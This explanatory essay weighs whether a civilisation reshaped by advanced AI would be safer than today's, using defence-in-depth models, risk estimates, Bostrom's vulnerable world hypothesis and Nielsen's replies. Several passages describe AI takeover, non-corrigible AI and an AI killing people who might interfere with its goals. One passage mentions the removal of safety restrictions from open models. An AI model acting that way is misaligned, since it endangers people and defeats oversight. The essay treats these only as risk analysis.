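# Would a civilisation reshaped by advanced AI be better or worse able to protect itself than today's?

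## What does it mean for a civilisation to be able to protect itself?

A civilisation protects itself against catastrophe by preventing disasters, containing those it fails to prevent, and recovering from those it fails to contain. Today's civilisation does some of each. Astronomers track asteroids, laboratories develop vaccines, and nuclear powers negotiate limits on their weapons. In a *post-AI civilisation*, AI systems would do most research, administration and defence work, whether or not humans still directed them. That could make it better or worse at protecting itself than today's civilisation.

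AI can strengthen threats as well as defences, so its power alone doesn't determine whether a civilisation becomes better able to protect itself. A system that helps researchers find a vaccine sooner may also help someone develop a dangerous virus. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could wipe people out, puts the likelihood of extinction from threats outside human control at extremely low and finds far more uncertainty about the threats that people create. If people create most of the danger, the same growth in knowledge and wealth increases both the danger and the ability to defend against it. According to the review, a more capable civilisation can do more damage to its environment, on purpose or by accident, but one that has learned to handle lesser catastrophes will also have more resources, coordination and foresight when something worse happens.

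*Protective capacity* is what a civilisation can do to prevent, contain and survive catastrophes. The *hazard rate* is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival until then. It depends on the threats as well as the capacity, so a town that doubles its fire brigade can still have more fires if its residents start storing petrol in their attics.

The kind of catastrophe also matters. A *global catastrophe* kills or ruins the lives of a large share of the world's people. An *existential catastrophe*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. A war that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* (UA.News, 2026) reports that a Lancet commission on threats to health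 identified 17 major dangers for the next 75 years. The commission judged that two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could cause human extinction, though with low probability. The other fifteen include natural pandemics and the climate crisis.

Risk compounds over time, so a brief spell of safety is worth less than it seems. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At 0.1% per century, it is 99%. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, uses a simple model in which every century has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries' worth of value at 20% risk and nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

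### Prevention, response and resilience

Harmful things without precedent happen all the time, and almost none of them threaten to kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), explain this by three layers of defence that a disaster would have to get through. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens at all. Response lowers the chance that a catastrophe already under way grows to global scale. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe goes on to finish off the survivors, and it rests on quite mundane facts, such as that some people live far from everyone else or have several years of food in store. (More broadly, resilience means the ability to keep essential functions going, or restore them, after a blow has landed. A hospital or a power grid can have it too.)

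Different disasters strain different layers. If terrorists release an engineered virus, prevention has already failed, but responders have a chance to stop the outbreak at each of the many steps through which it must grow. They would have no such chance after a large asteroid impact, because the damage would be global almost at once. An AI agent that set out to kill people so that they could not interfere with its objectives would strain the last layer most, because it could anticipate where survivors would hide.

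The three layers give a simple formula for the probability *p* that a particular risk causes extinction within some period:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe, once started, becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the catastrophe, once global, kills everyone or rules out recovery. The formula does not require the layers to be independent, because *g* and *e* are conditional on the earlier failures.

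Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of starting, a 20% chance of then going global, and a 5% chance of then killing all the survivors. The risk of extinction is the product of the three, 0.1%. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the risk, but equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects. Taking five points off the chance of starting halves the risk, taking five off the chance of going global cuts it by a quarter, and taking five off the chance of killing all the survivors eliminates it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask how many times they can halve each probability. Returns diminish within each layer of defence, so a large budget usually does best when planners spread it over all three. An asteroid impact is an exception. Its chance of going global is close to 1 and hard to reduce, so planners should spend the money on deflection and food supplies.

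The people alive at the time will care which layer improves. In the example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 10% times 20%, or 2%, and halving *e* does not change it.

If AI makes the disaster in this example twice as likely to start, raising *c* to 20%, while faster detection and faster vaccines cut *g* to 10%, the extinction risk is still 0.1%. But if the civilisation has also come to depend on automated supply chains that nobody can run by hand, and *e* has doubled to 10%, the risk doubles to 0.2% despite the better medicine. These numbers are invented, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues anticipated changes like these. They note that technical progress may bring threats that spread faster as well as chances to respond faster. They also note that more automation means larger systems running without human involvement, which may give damage more ways to cascade, and that growing specialisation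 and global interdependence may erode resilience without any obvious event to signal the loss.

The formula handles only one risk at a time and leaves out how a measure at one layer affects the others. Restrictions on movement during a pandemic might slow the spread but also slow the research that would have made the disease survivable. One disaster can also disable the defences against the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues draw on the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, leaving the airport too crowded to keep taxiing and departing planes on separate routes as usual.

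*p* is also limited to extinction. A civilisation could keep all three layers intact and still lose most of its future, for example under a tyranny that no one could ever remove. That would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one, and advanced AI makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

### How well the present world does

Any comparison with a post-AI civilisation needs a baseline, and the present record is uneven.

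Covid-19 tested the defences against pandemics. Toby Ord discusses the results in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk about how the risks had changed since his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He counts the vaccines as a striking success, because experts had expected to wait at least a couple of years and several quite different vaccines were ready within one. But he had held the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control in very high regard, and he thinks neither lived up to it. Unity against the common threat lasted a few months before political divisions ended it. Afterwards Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on defence against the next pandemic, without even the usual burst of panic spending.

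The great success in controlling nuclear weapons is that stockpiles fell for decades after 1986, but the agreements behind that restraint have weakened. New START, the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, could not be renewed again and was due to expire in February 2026. Ord thought arsenals would most likely grow afterwards. The remaining weapons are enough to cause a global catastrophe. The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* (2026) summarises the views of the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who points to several past near misses and estimates that existing weapons could kill roughly half of humanity, mostly through nuclear winter and famine. Whether they could kill everyone is disputed. Ord knew of no established scientific pathway by which an all-out war with the arsenals of the time could lead to extinction, while the Lancet commission treats nuclear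 famine as a possible one.

Humanity's best work on prevention has been on asteroids, or at least on the tracking that prevention requires. Astronomers track over 99% of large near-Earth objects, according to expanding.mind's *The Precipice*, a mind map of Ord's book and so a second-hand source. Humanity is less prepared for the aftermath of an impact. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of regional resilience to seven kinds of catastrophe, including asteroid and comet impacts, found no place on Earth that is resilient to all of them. Australia came out best, but even it would need continued trade and international cooperation. The study calls for more investment in food security, but it also finds that the qualities that help (isolation, self-sufficiency, good government, decentralisation) often conflict. The risk from asteroids is also tiny. indy100's *Scientists warn humanity has a '1 in 6' change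 of dying out* reports Ord's estimate of one in a million per century and the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti's estimate of about one in 300 million.

The best-known estimate of the total risk is Ord's own. In 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at one in six, a figure that others often quote as the risk by 2100. Of the individual risks, he put unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend, at one in ten, pandemics at one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each. These were his best guesses, mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten. In the 2024 talk he gave no new numbers and said that none had "moved that far", though he thought the risk had fallen for climate change, risen for nuclear war, and changed in mixed ways for pandemics and AI. By November 2025, in Metacast's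 *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now", while allowing that AI might well cause no catastrophe.

Guesses like Ord's one in six vary widely. Thorstad cites a 50% chance of civilisational collapse by 2100 from the astronomer Martin Rees, and a median of 19% for extinction by the same date from participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to all such estimates for AI, though not to forecasting in general. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reissued in 2026, argues that these probabilities come from no validated model or method, and that their precision misleads people who have to act on them. This objection raises doubts about Ord's total, because its largest component, the risk from AI, is also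 its least testable.

Forecasters can do somewhat better with global catastrophes, because they can check their forecasts against smaller disasters of the same kind. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of many sizes, up to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. They put catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050, and about a billion deaths from AI at under 5%. The 8.5% is not directly comparable with Ord's one in six, because it covers a shorter period and humanity could recover from most of the outcomes it includes.

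### Three comparisons

"Better protected" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

Being better able to protect itself can mean that a civilisation has more protective capacity, such as better sensors, faster medicine and larger reserves. A post-AI civilisation could easily have all of these and still be in more danger than today's, if threats had grown faster than defences. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes an extreme case, in which some level of technology destroys civilisation by default unless governance changes greatly.

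Being better able to protect itself can mean that a civilisation faces lower risk overall, including the danger of the transition to advanced AI, or that it faces lower risk once it has made the transition safely. These two meanings are easy to confuse when using Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. More than half of that risk comes from unaligned AI, which is largely a danger of the transition itself. Comparing the whole figure with the risk in a world where AI has turned out well therefore wrongly counts the danger of the transition as part of the risk of today's world. Simply subtracting the risk from unaligned AI leaves about one in fifteen for everything else.

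An example with round numbers makes the difference plain. Suppose a world without advanced AI runs a 7% existential risk each century. Suppose that building advanced AI carries a single 10% chance of existential catastrophe, and that a civilisation which comes through then faces 1% a century. The first two numbers are close to Ord's; the third is made up. The cumulative risk is then:

| Centuries | Without advanced AI | With it, transition included | With it, given a safe transition |
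|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 11.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 19.6% | 12.7% | 3.0% |

Given a safe transition, the post-AI world is far safer from the start. With the risk of the transition included, it is less safe than today's world over one century but safer over two. The reversal happens because the 10% is a step risk, which a civilisation incurs once, while the 7% is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. It also depends on the made-up 1% staying at 1%. If the later rate were also 7%, the gain in safety would never offset the risk of the transition. Assuming that the rate stays low is in effect the time of perils hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Ord calls the resulting condition, in which existential risk is low and stays low, *existential security*.

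The last column also involves a selection effect, because the civilisations that come through safely would probably be those with competent institutions or those for which AI proved easy to align. Those advantages would explain some of their later safety, and these civilisations might have done rather well without AI too.

Whether a civilisation reshaped by AI would protect itself better than today's is mainly a question about the second and third comparisons, lower risk overall and lower risk given a safe transition. Extra capacity is evidence of lower risk in either sense only if we also know how the threats have changed.

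## What could a civilisation reshaped by AI look like?

How safe people would be after a successful transition depends on what kind of civilisation results. Forecasts differ on at least five features that affect how well it could protect itself.

Power could lie with one actor or with many. A government that alone controlled the most capable AI could stop anyone else from building an engineered virus, but no one could restrain that government. Rival powers could restrain one another, but they could also go to war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither arrangement is automatically safe, and that the consequences depend on factors such as accountability and whether people can contest decisions.

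Humans could go on making the important decisions, or AI systems could take over. A large grey area lies between the two, where humans formally approve what the systems recommend but no longer understand it well enough to refuse.

Dangerous capabilities could stay with a few organisations or reach almost everyone, and falling prices make them hard to contain. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. So even if the best systems stopped improving tomorrow, a great many people could eventually afford AI tasks that are now very expensive. In one of the report's examples, an AI run found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating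 system and drafted patches for them. An attacker could use the same capability to find flaws to exploit.

AI could automate only office work, or it could also automate factories, mines and power stations. The difference matters because a vaccine that AI designs in an afternoon protects nobody until someone makes and delivers the doses. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, describes three phases of physical automation: AI directs human workers, then autonomous machines build more machines, and finally manufacturers arrange matter with atomic precision.

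Change could also level off or continue. Genewein and colleagues think human-level AI might bring a series of transformations. In that case, defenders might finish each set of defences just as it went out of date.

### Five forms

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, sort the possibilities with a decision tree. Transformative AI, which they define as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives by some date with probability *p*₁. If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions, beyond human interference, with probability *p*₂. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing with probability *p*₃. An AI that starts with good goals may still be unable to correct them when circumstances change, with probability *p*₄. (An AI that can is *corrigible*.) The chance of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment,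 is then:

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

With invented values of 80%, 50%, 20% and 20%, the chance of doom is 14.4%. Nearly half of that comes from AI that began with good goals.

The tree assigns no existential risk from AI to any world without a takeover, because Growiec and Prettner deliberately leave out accidents and misuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) covers some of what they omit. Barnett and Scher rate four political responses to AI for the risks of losing control, misuse, war and harmful lock-in, where bad values or institutions become very hard to change. The ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher openly favour one of the responses, a global halt.

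The two works between them suggest five forms that a civilisation could take:

| Form | Power | Who decides | Dangerous capabilities | Physical automation | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Many actors | Humans | Widespread | Limited | Slow |
| Plural world | Many actors | Humans and AI | Widespread unless institutions restrict them | Growing | Fast |
| Dominant state | One government | Its leaders, with AI | Closely held | Extensive | Very fast |
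| Managed halt | States bound by agreement | Humans | Restricted | Limited | Deliberately slow |
| AI rule | One AI system | AI | Held by the AI | Nearly complete | Very fast |

Neither work rates these worlds by prevention, response and resilience, so what follows about the layers is inference.

A plateau in AI progress is the mildest case and only just counts as a post-AI civilisation. Growiec and Prettner call this case "more of the same", with a small to moderate rise in economic growth. The Centre for Future Generations imagines smaller, cheaper models that run locally, and describes two possible outcomes, one with resilience and trust and the other with cyberattacks and a public backlash. Resilience is probably the strongest layer of protection in this case, because people still know how to run most things and local systems needn't all fail together. Prevention is the weakest, because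 malicious people can get cheap tools and nobody has much power to stop them.

In a plural world, AI improves much further, but no person, state or machine rules the rest. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) describes eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, including government systems that check the AI of companies and of other branches of government. Such a world should respond well to threats, because many independent teams could attack a problem in different ways, as they did with the Covid vaccines. Prevention would again be harder, because a single reckless actor could start a disaster. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of misuse and loss of control as high in their closest scenario, in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone. They also doubt that it would last, because governments would step in once AI became important to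 national security. The plural world in *Agentic AI* has much stronger institutions than that scenario, but it is unclear whether anyone can build them.

A dominant state would have the opposite problem. In Barnett and Scher's version, the United States government races to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field) and uses it to shut down rival projects. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a milder version called "The New '90s", which geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises as American power with other actors trailing behind. The dominant state need not be American. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the race to automate industry. A dominant state would be well able to prevent terrorist attacks, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low, but they rate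 the risks of loss of control, war and lock-in as high. Resilience would suffer if every region relied on the same systems and no independent power remained to help if those systems failed.

A managed halt relies most on prevention. Governments would first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use it for as long as safety research needed, perhaps decades. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low and the risk of lock-in as middling, though they concede that a halt is difficult to achieve and isn't a complete strategy. This future would improve response least, because AI would help medicine and science less. If rivals enforced limits on AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects rather than by agreement, the risk of war would be high.

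AI rule is the form to which Growiec and Prettner give most attention. They expect a *singleton*, a world order with one highest decision-maker able to prevent threats to its own rule, because software can copy itself across all available hardware and small leads in ability would compound as AI improved itself. In the best branch the AI is aligned and corrigible, and growth could reach 20% to 30% a year, against about 1.75% without a takeover. All three layers might then be excellent against outside threats. But the same goals and the same system would lie behind all three, so one flaw could disable them together. In one of Growiec and Prettner's failure scenarios the AI simply stops working, and people can't operate the factories it has built. (People could also arrive at AI rule slowly, with no moment of takeover, by handing over one decision after another, as in the scenarios that *Why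 do we need social singularity?* (2026) reviews.)

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that society should aim for *viatopia*, an intermediate state from which it can steer towards an excellent future without having already decided what that future is. He thinks such a society might need very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war, among other things. But his formal definition requires only that its expected value be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 40% chance of extinction could therefore qualify as a viatopia if its future would otherwise be superb.

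### How far experts disagree

The arrival dates for transformative AI that Growiec and Prettner collected in early 2025 ranged from 2027 to 2047. In August 2026, Binder wrote in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that no one knows whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the work humans can do, at a competitive cost) will arrive in 2030 or 2050. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, one of the main unresolved questions is the gap between AI's performance on clean, well-defined tasks and on messy real-world work.

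Disagreement about the physical economy is wider still. Binder used the American government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast the economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers. He concludes that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. The economy now consumes about four-fifths of what it makes because extra factories are useless without people to staff them, a limit that robots would remove. Starting from today's factories, though, the first doubling of overall production would take several years. Binder contrasts this with a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade. The two figures measure different things, and Binder objects that the lower one in effect assumes AI stays at its 2023 abilities. His own figure assumes that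 general AI has already arrived. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), made the criticism that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could keep itself going without any human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. He stresses that robots often break down and that much of what chip-factory workers know isn't in any textbook. Cotra expects AI systems to learn this knowledge through training or by trial and error.

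If Lee is right that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of human workers, a pandemic that killed or confined them would also cripple the automated defences. If Cotra is right, the defences could keep running through such a pandemic, but an AI that turned against people would no longer need them alive.

### Probably safer, but riskier on average

Suppose, using invented numbers, that today's civilisation faces a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per decade, and that nobody knows which of three kinds of civilisation AI will produce.

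| New civilisation | Chance of this outcome | Risk per decade | Contribution to average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very safe | 60% | 0.01% | 0.006% |
| As risky as today | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Very dangerous | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Average | | | about 2.2% |

The new civilisation is probably safer than today's, and there is an 80% chance that it is no worse. Yet its average risk is more than twice today's, because the average accounts for how bad each outcome is as well as how likely it is. Risk can fall by at most one percentage point from today's 1%, but it rises by nine points in the very dangerous case. If the chance of the very dangerous case fell to 8%, and the chance of the very safe case rose by the same amount, the average risk would roughly equal today's.

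The result changes over longer periods. If every rate stayed constant, today's civilisation would have a 90% chance of surviving a century and the new one 85%. Over a thousand years, today's would have a 37% chance and the new one 67%, with the new one moving ahead after about 270 years. A very dangerous civilisation would probably perish early, while a very safe one would still exist. People who accept every number in the table could therefore prefer today's world if they care mostly about the next few generations, or the new one if they care mostly about the distant future.

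A lot also depends on whether people can fix a dangerous civilisation once they live in it. If they could cut the 10% rate to 1% after the first decade, the new civilisation's chance of surviving a century would rise from 85% to 94%, which is better than today's. This is a reason to worry about any form of civilisation that is hard to correct, even if it looks safe at the start.

People want more from AI than survival. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. With growth of 20% a year and a 1% discount on future welfare, the planner would accept a 59% risk if welfare kept rising with the logarithm of consumption. If welfare instead approached a ceiling, as it does when people are more averse to risk, the planner would accept a risk of less than one in 100,000. People who agree on every probability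 could therefore still disagree about whether to go ahead.

### Can anyone predict so unfamiliar a society?

There is good reason to doubt detailed pictures of life after AI, including the five forms if they are read as an exhaustive list. Nobody in 1700 could have described the defences of 2026, and a civilisation full of superintelligent machines would be stranger still. This is a weaker reason to doubt claims about constraints.

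Some constraints are physical. Genewein and colleagues point out that even superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Software can copy itself, but robots can't do so without metal, motors and a factory. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) therefore starts from how long factories take to build and how many components suppliers can make. For new technologies, the research organisation Epoch AI similarly recommends assuming an AI with stated abilities, then estimating the time or resources it would need to develop the technology. This kind of forecast has a precedent in the work of the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1945 used tables like Binder's to project America's steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But Leontief was projecting five years ahead, and Binder concedes that his own assumption of unchanged technology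 would fail within a few doublings.

Incentives and competition also suggest some features of such a civilisation. If automated economies doubled every year, a country that automated two years before its rival would have four times its rival's production. Binder concludes that restraint would be unstable, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be vastly richer than those that didn't. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition is also likely to push armies and companies to stop waiting for human approval, because those that wait are slower than those that don't. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* argues that superintelligence tends to concentrate power, because human labour soon becomes worthless.

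These pressures make some outcomes more likely but do not guarantee any of them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. Rivals might hold back if they believed that winning could kill them too, but no general model can predict whether particular leaders would believe this at a particular time. Nor can anyone infer from physics or economics what the eventual rulers, human or otherwise, will want. No one can know in advance which technologies a much larger research effort will discover, or whether they will be easier to use for attack than for defence.

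## Could new technologies outrun any defence?

A much larger research effort might discover something that no defence could stop, or none that anyone could put in place in time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or bring mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls, some grey ones and no black ones. Bostrom attributes the lack of black balls to luck, because nobody has been especially careful about what to draw.

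Nuclear weapons show how much can depend on a technical detail. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he couldn't know how hard a bomb would be to build. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the students it turned away would have tried to guess the reason. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might have responded to the destruction of a few cities by confiscating glass and batteries,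 raiding homes and summarily executing offenders.

A very destructive technology need not be expensive. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only around $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, and other dangerous technologies may not have a similar obstacle.

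### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, roughly the present state of the world, has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, particularly when countries see their vital security at stake. People and states have a wide range of motives, many of them self-interested, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

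Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today), or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. That would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. He mentions a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe but mostly sets it aside, because people would accept drastic measures to prevent disasters much less severe than extinction.

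He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and only one of them requires anybody to want destruction.

The easy nuclear bomb is Bostrom's example of Type 1, in which a technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. How easy the technology has to be to count as Type 1 depends on how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions, he thinks civilisation in its present condition would probably last only a few years.

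Reducing the number of people who want destruction would help little. Suppose nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing destroyer or 100,000, and each factor of ten in between is equally likely. Halving the number of willing destroyers would then prevent devastation in only about 6% of cases, because halving is about 0.3 of a factor of ten and the range covers five. Bostrom reasons the same way and suggests a 5% or 10% reduction in risk.

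Type 2a covers technologies that give powerful actors a reason to cause destruction. Bostrom's example is a safe first strike. During the Cold War each superpower could hide nuclear missiles in submarines, so neither could attack and hope to escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have survived fairly well while the other was helpless. Leaders with ordinary motives could then have started a war out of fear that the other side would strike first.

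In Type 2b, very many people each do a little harm, and the combined effect devastates civilisation. The example is a worse version of global warming, in which the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. Bostrom suspects that if a damaging action saved each person even 1% of their income, half the world's population might take it.

Type 0 is devastation by accident. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that sets off a reaction turning ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this and consider the probability negligible, but experts do make mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, expected a yield of 6 megatonnes and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would stay inert. A vulnerability counts as Type 0 only if the people in charge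 would have gone ahead even if they had all been cooperating. If they took a known risk because they feared a rival would get there first, the vulnerability would be Type 2a. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might produce a vulnerability of that kind.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis includes no prediction of which technology will be the black ball or when someone will draw it. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed. Someone may invent an affordable defence that closes the vulnerability, and strong enough policing and global governance could stabilise the world in the meantime, though whoever held those powers would pose new dangers.

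A post-AI civilisation might also have left the default condition. A dominant state might have left it through close policing, and under AI rule the range of human motives might hardly matter. A plural world, however, would probably keep all three features. So even if the hypothesis were certainly true, it would matter much more for some of the five forms of civilisation than for others.

### Is there a black ball in the urn?

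Nielsen's *Friendly World Hypothesis* is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if they remain in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range, with many degrees of vulnerability between them.

One argument for a friendly world is that natural processes have been producing new arrangements of matter for billions of years. If some arrangement of water molecules could freeze all the oceans, like the fictional ice-nine, chance would presumably have produced it by now, and we would not exist. Nielsen accepts this up to a point. But there are so many possible arrangements that a random search covers almost none of them, even over the whole history of the Earth. People who understand how water behaves can search deliberately for the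 dangerous ones, much as physicists deliberately worked towards the atomic bomb.

He also imagines a planet with a vulnerability that its inhabitants would think absurd until shortly before they could trigger it. The atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and the sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and release its oxygen, which keeps the fire going. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the whole surface burning.

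The example weakens the inference from a safe past to a safe future, since the magnesium planet had a safe past too. It doesn't make Earth any more likely to have such a secret. Vulnerability also depends on more than the laws of physics. For instance, whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends on what people's immune systems have already been exposed to.

### Faster discovery and slower defence

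Nielsen applies these ideas to superintelligence in two essays and concludes that the danger would remain even if AI systems did what people told them to do. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) starts from the premise that deep understanding enables both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. He doesn't see how anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons.

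*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) illustrates the same point with viruses. Doctors who use modified viruses to deliver gene therapies want those viruses to infect human cells and escape the immune system. Researchers who learn to control immune evasion, side effects or the rate of spread can usually use that control to make a virus more harmful. Nielsen admits that this is a rule of thumb. He thinks logic can't settle whether deeper understanding does more good than harm overall, because that is a factual question about the universe.

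Superintelligence would speed up the discovery of unknown threats, perhaps by ten or a hundred times, and reduce the expertise and money needed to exploit them. Work on dangerous viruses currently takes a skilled team, but a superintelligent adviser could supply most of the skill.

Defences wouldn't automatically speed up by as much. Creating a threat can be much easier than defending against it, as with a fire in a city. New threats often require a response from the whole of society, including laws, inspections, building standards and agreements between countries, and institutions are slow to put these in place.

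Nielsen argues that aligned AI doesn't solve this problem, because other people will build systems without the same restrictions. An AI company may train its model to refuse a request for a deadly virus, but a military laboratory, or a drug company with a good medical reason, may want a model that will help. People can also remove the restrictions from models that anyone can download, as one research group did for a few hundred dollars. Obedient, polite AI systems also sell better, which brings in money for building more powerful ones. Nielsen thinks this happened with ChatGPT, which owed much of its success to an alignment technique that uses human ratings to shape the model's behaviour. Work meant to make AI safe can therefore make the dangerous knowledge available sooner.

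Some readers thought Nielsen opposed aligning AI, so he added a postscript. He wants people to keep control of AI systems, but he regards that as only one part of safety. An excellent swimmer with weak arms should strengthen them, he writes, but a swimmer who trained only arm strength would end up swimming worse.

### The supply of safety

Nielsen's remedy is a larger "supply of safety", meaning more of whatever prevents people from discovering or deploying technologies that could end civilisation. Markets provide a good deal of safety on their own. Passengers avoid airlines whose planes crash, and airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Markets do badly when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with carbon emissions. Nielsen expects many of AI's dangers to have both features. A company that builds a biological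 model will take credit for new drugs but is unlikely to accept responsibility when somebody else uses its methods to design a weapon.

Nielsen uses fire as an example of how a society can supply safety that the market would not. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year, nearly 2% of GDP, on fire-resistant materials, compliance with the fire code, and systems to detect and respond to fires. Nobody tries to invent a match that can't burn down a house. Nielsen thinks restricting a single AI model is like trying to invent such a match, and he would rather make the world around the model harder to damage.

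Something similar may be possible for biology. Laboratories built to contain dangerous airborne germs cost very roughly $1,000 per square foot, at most a few times the price of property in San Francisco. This suggests that a rich society could afford to secure its buildings against germs if biological disasters became common or severe enough. Nielsen also mentions the more speculative idea of wearable devices that would detect a new pathogen and immediately adjust the wearer's immune system.

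He offers no complete programme, and says nobody has one. Most successful safety systems rely on surveillance, so his main proposal is to design surveillance that can't easily be used for oppression. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could check orders for dangerous sequences without decrypting them, and nuclear inspectors could verify a fact about a warhead without learning its design. In his 2023 notes he also considers taxing AI companies for the harm their products do. None of these measures would be a permanent solution, because every civilisation, including one made up of machines, would have to keep supplying enough safety for whatever its members invented next.

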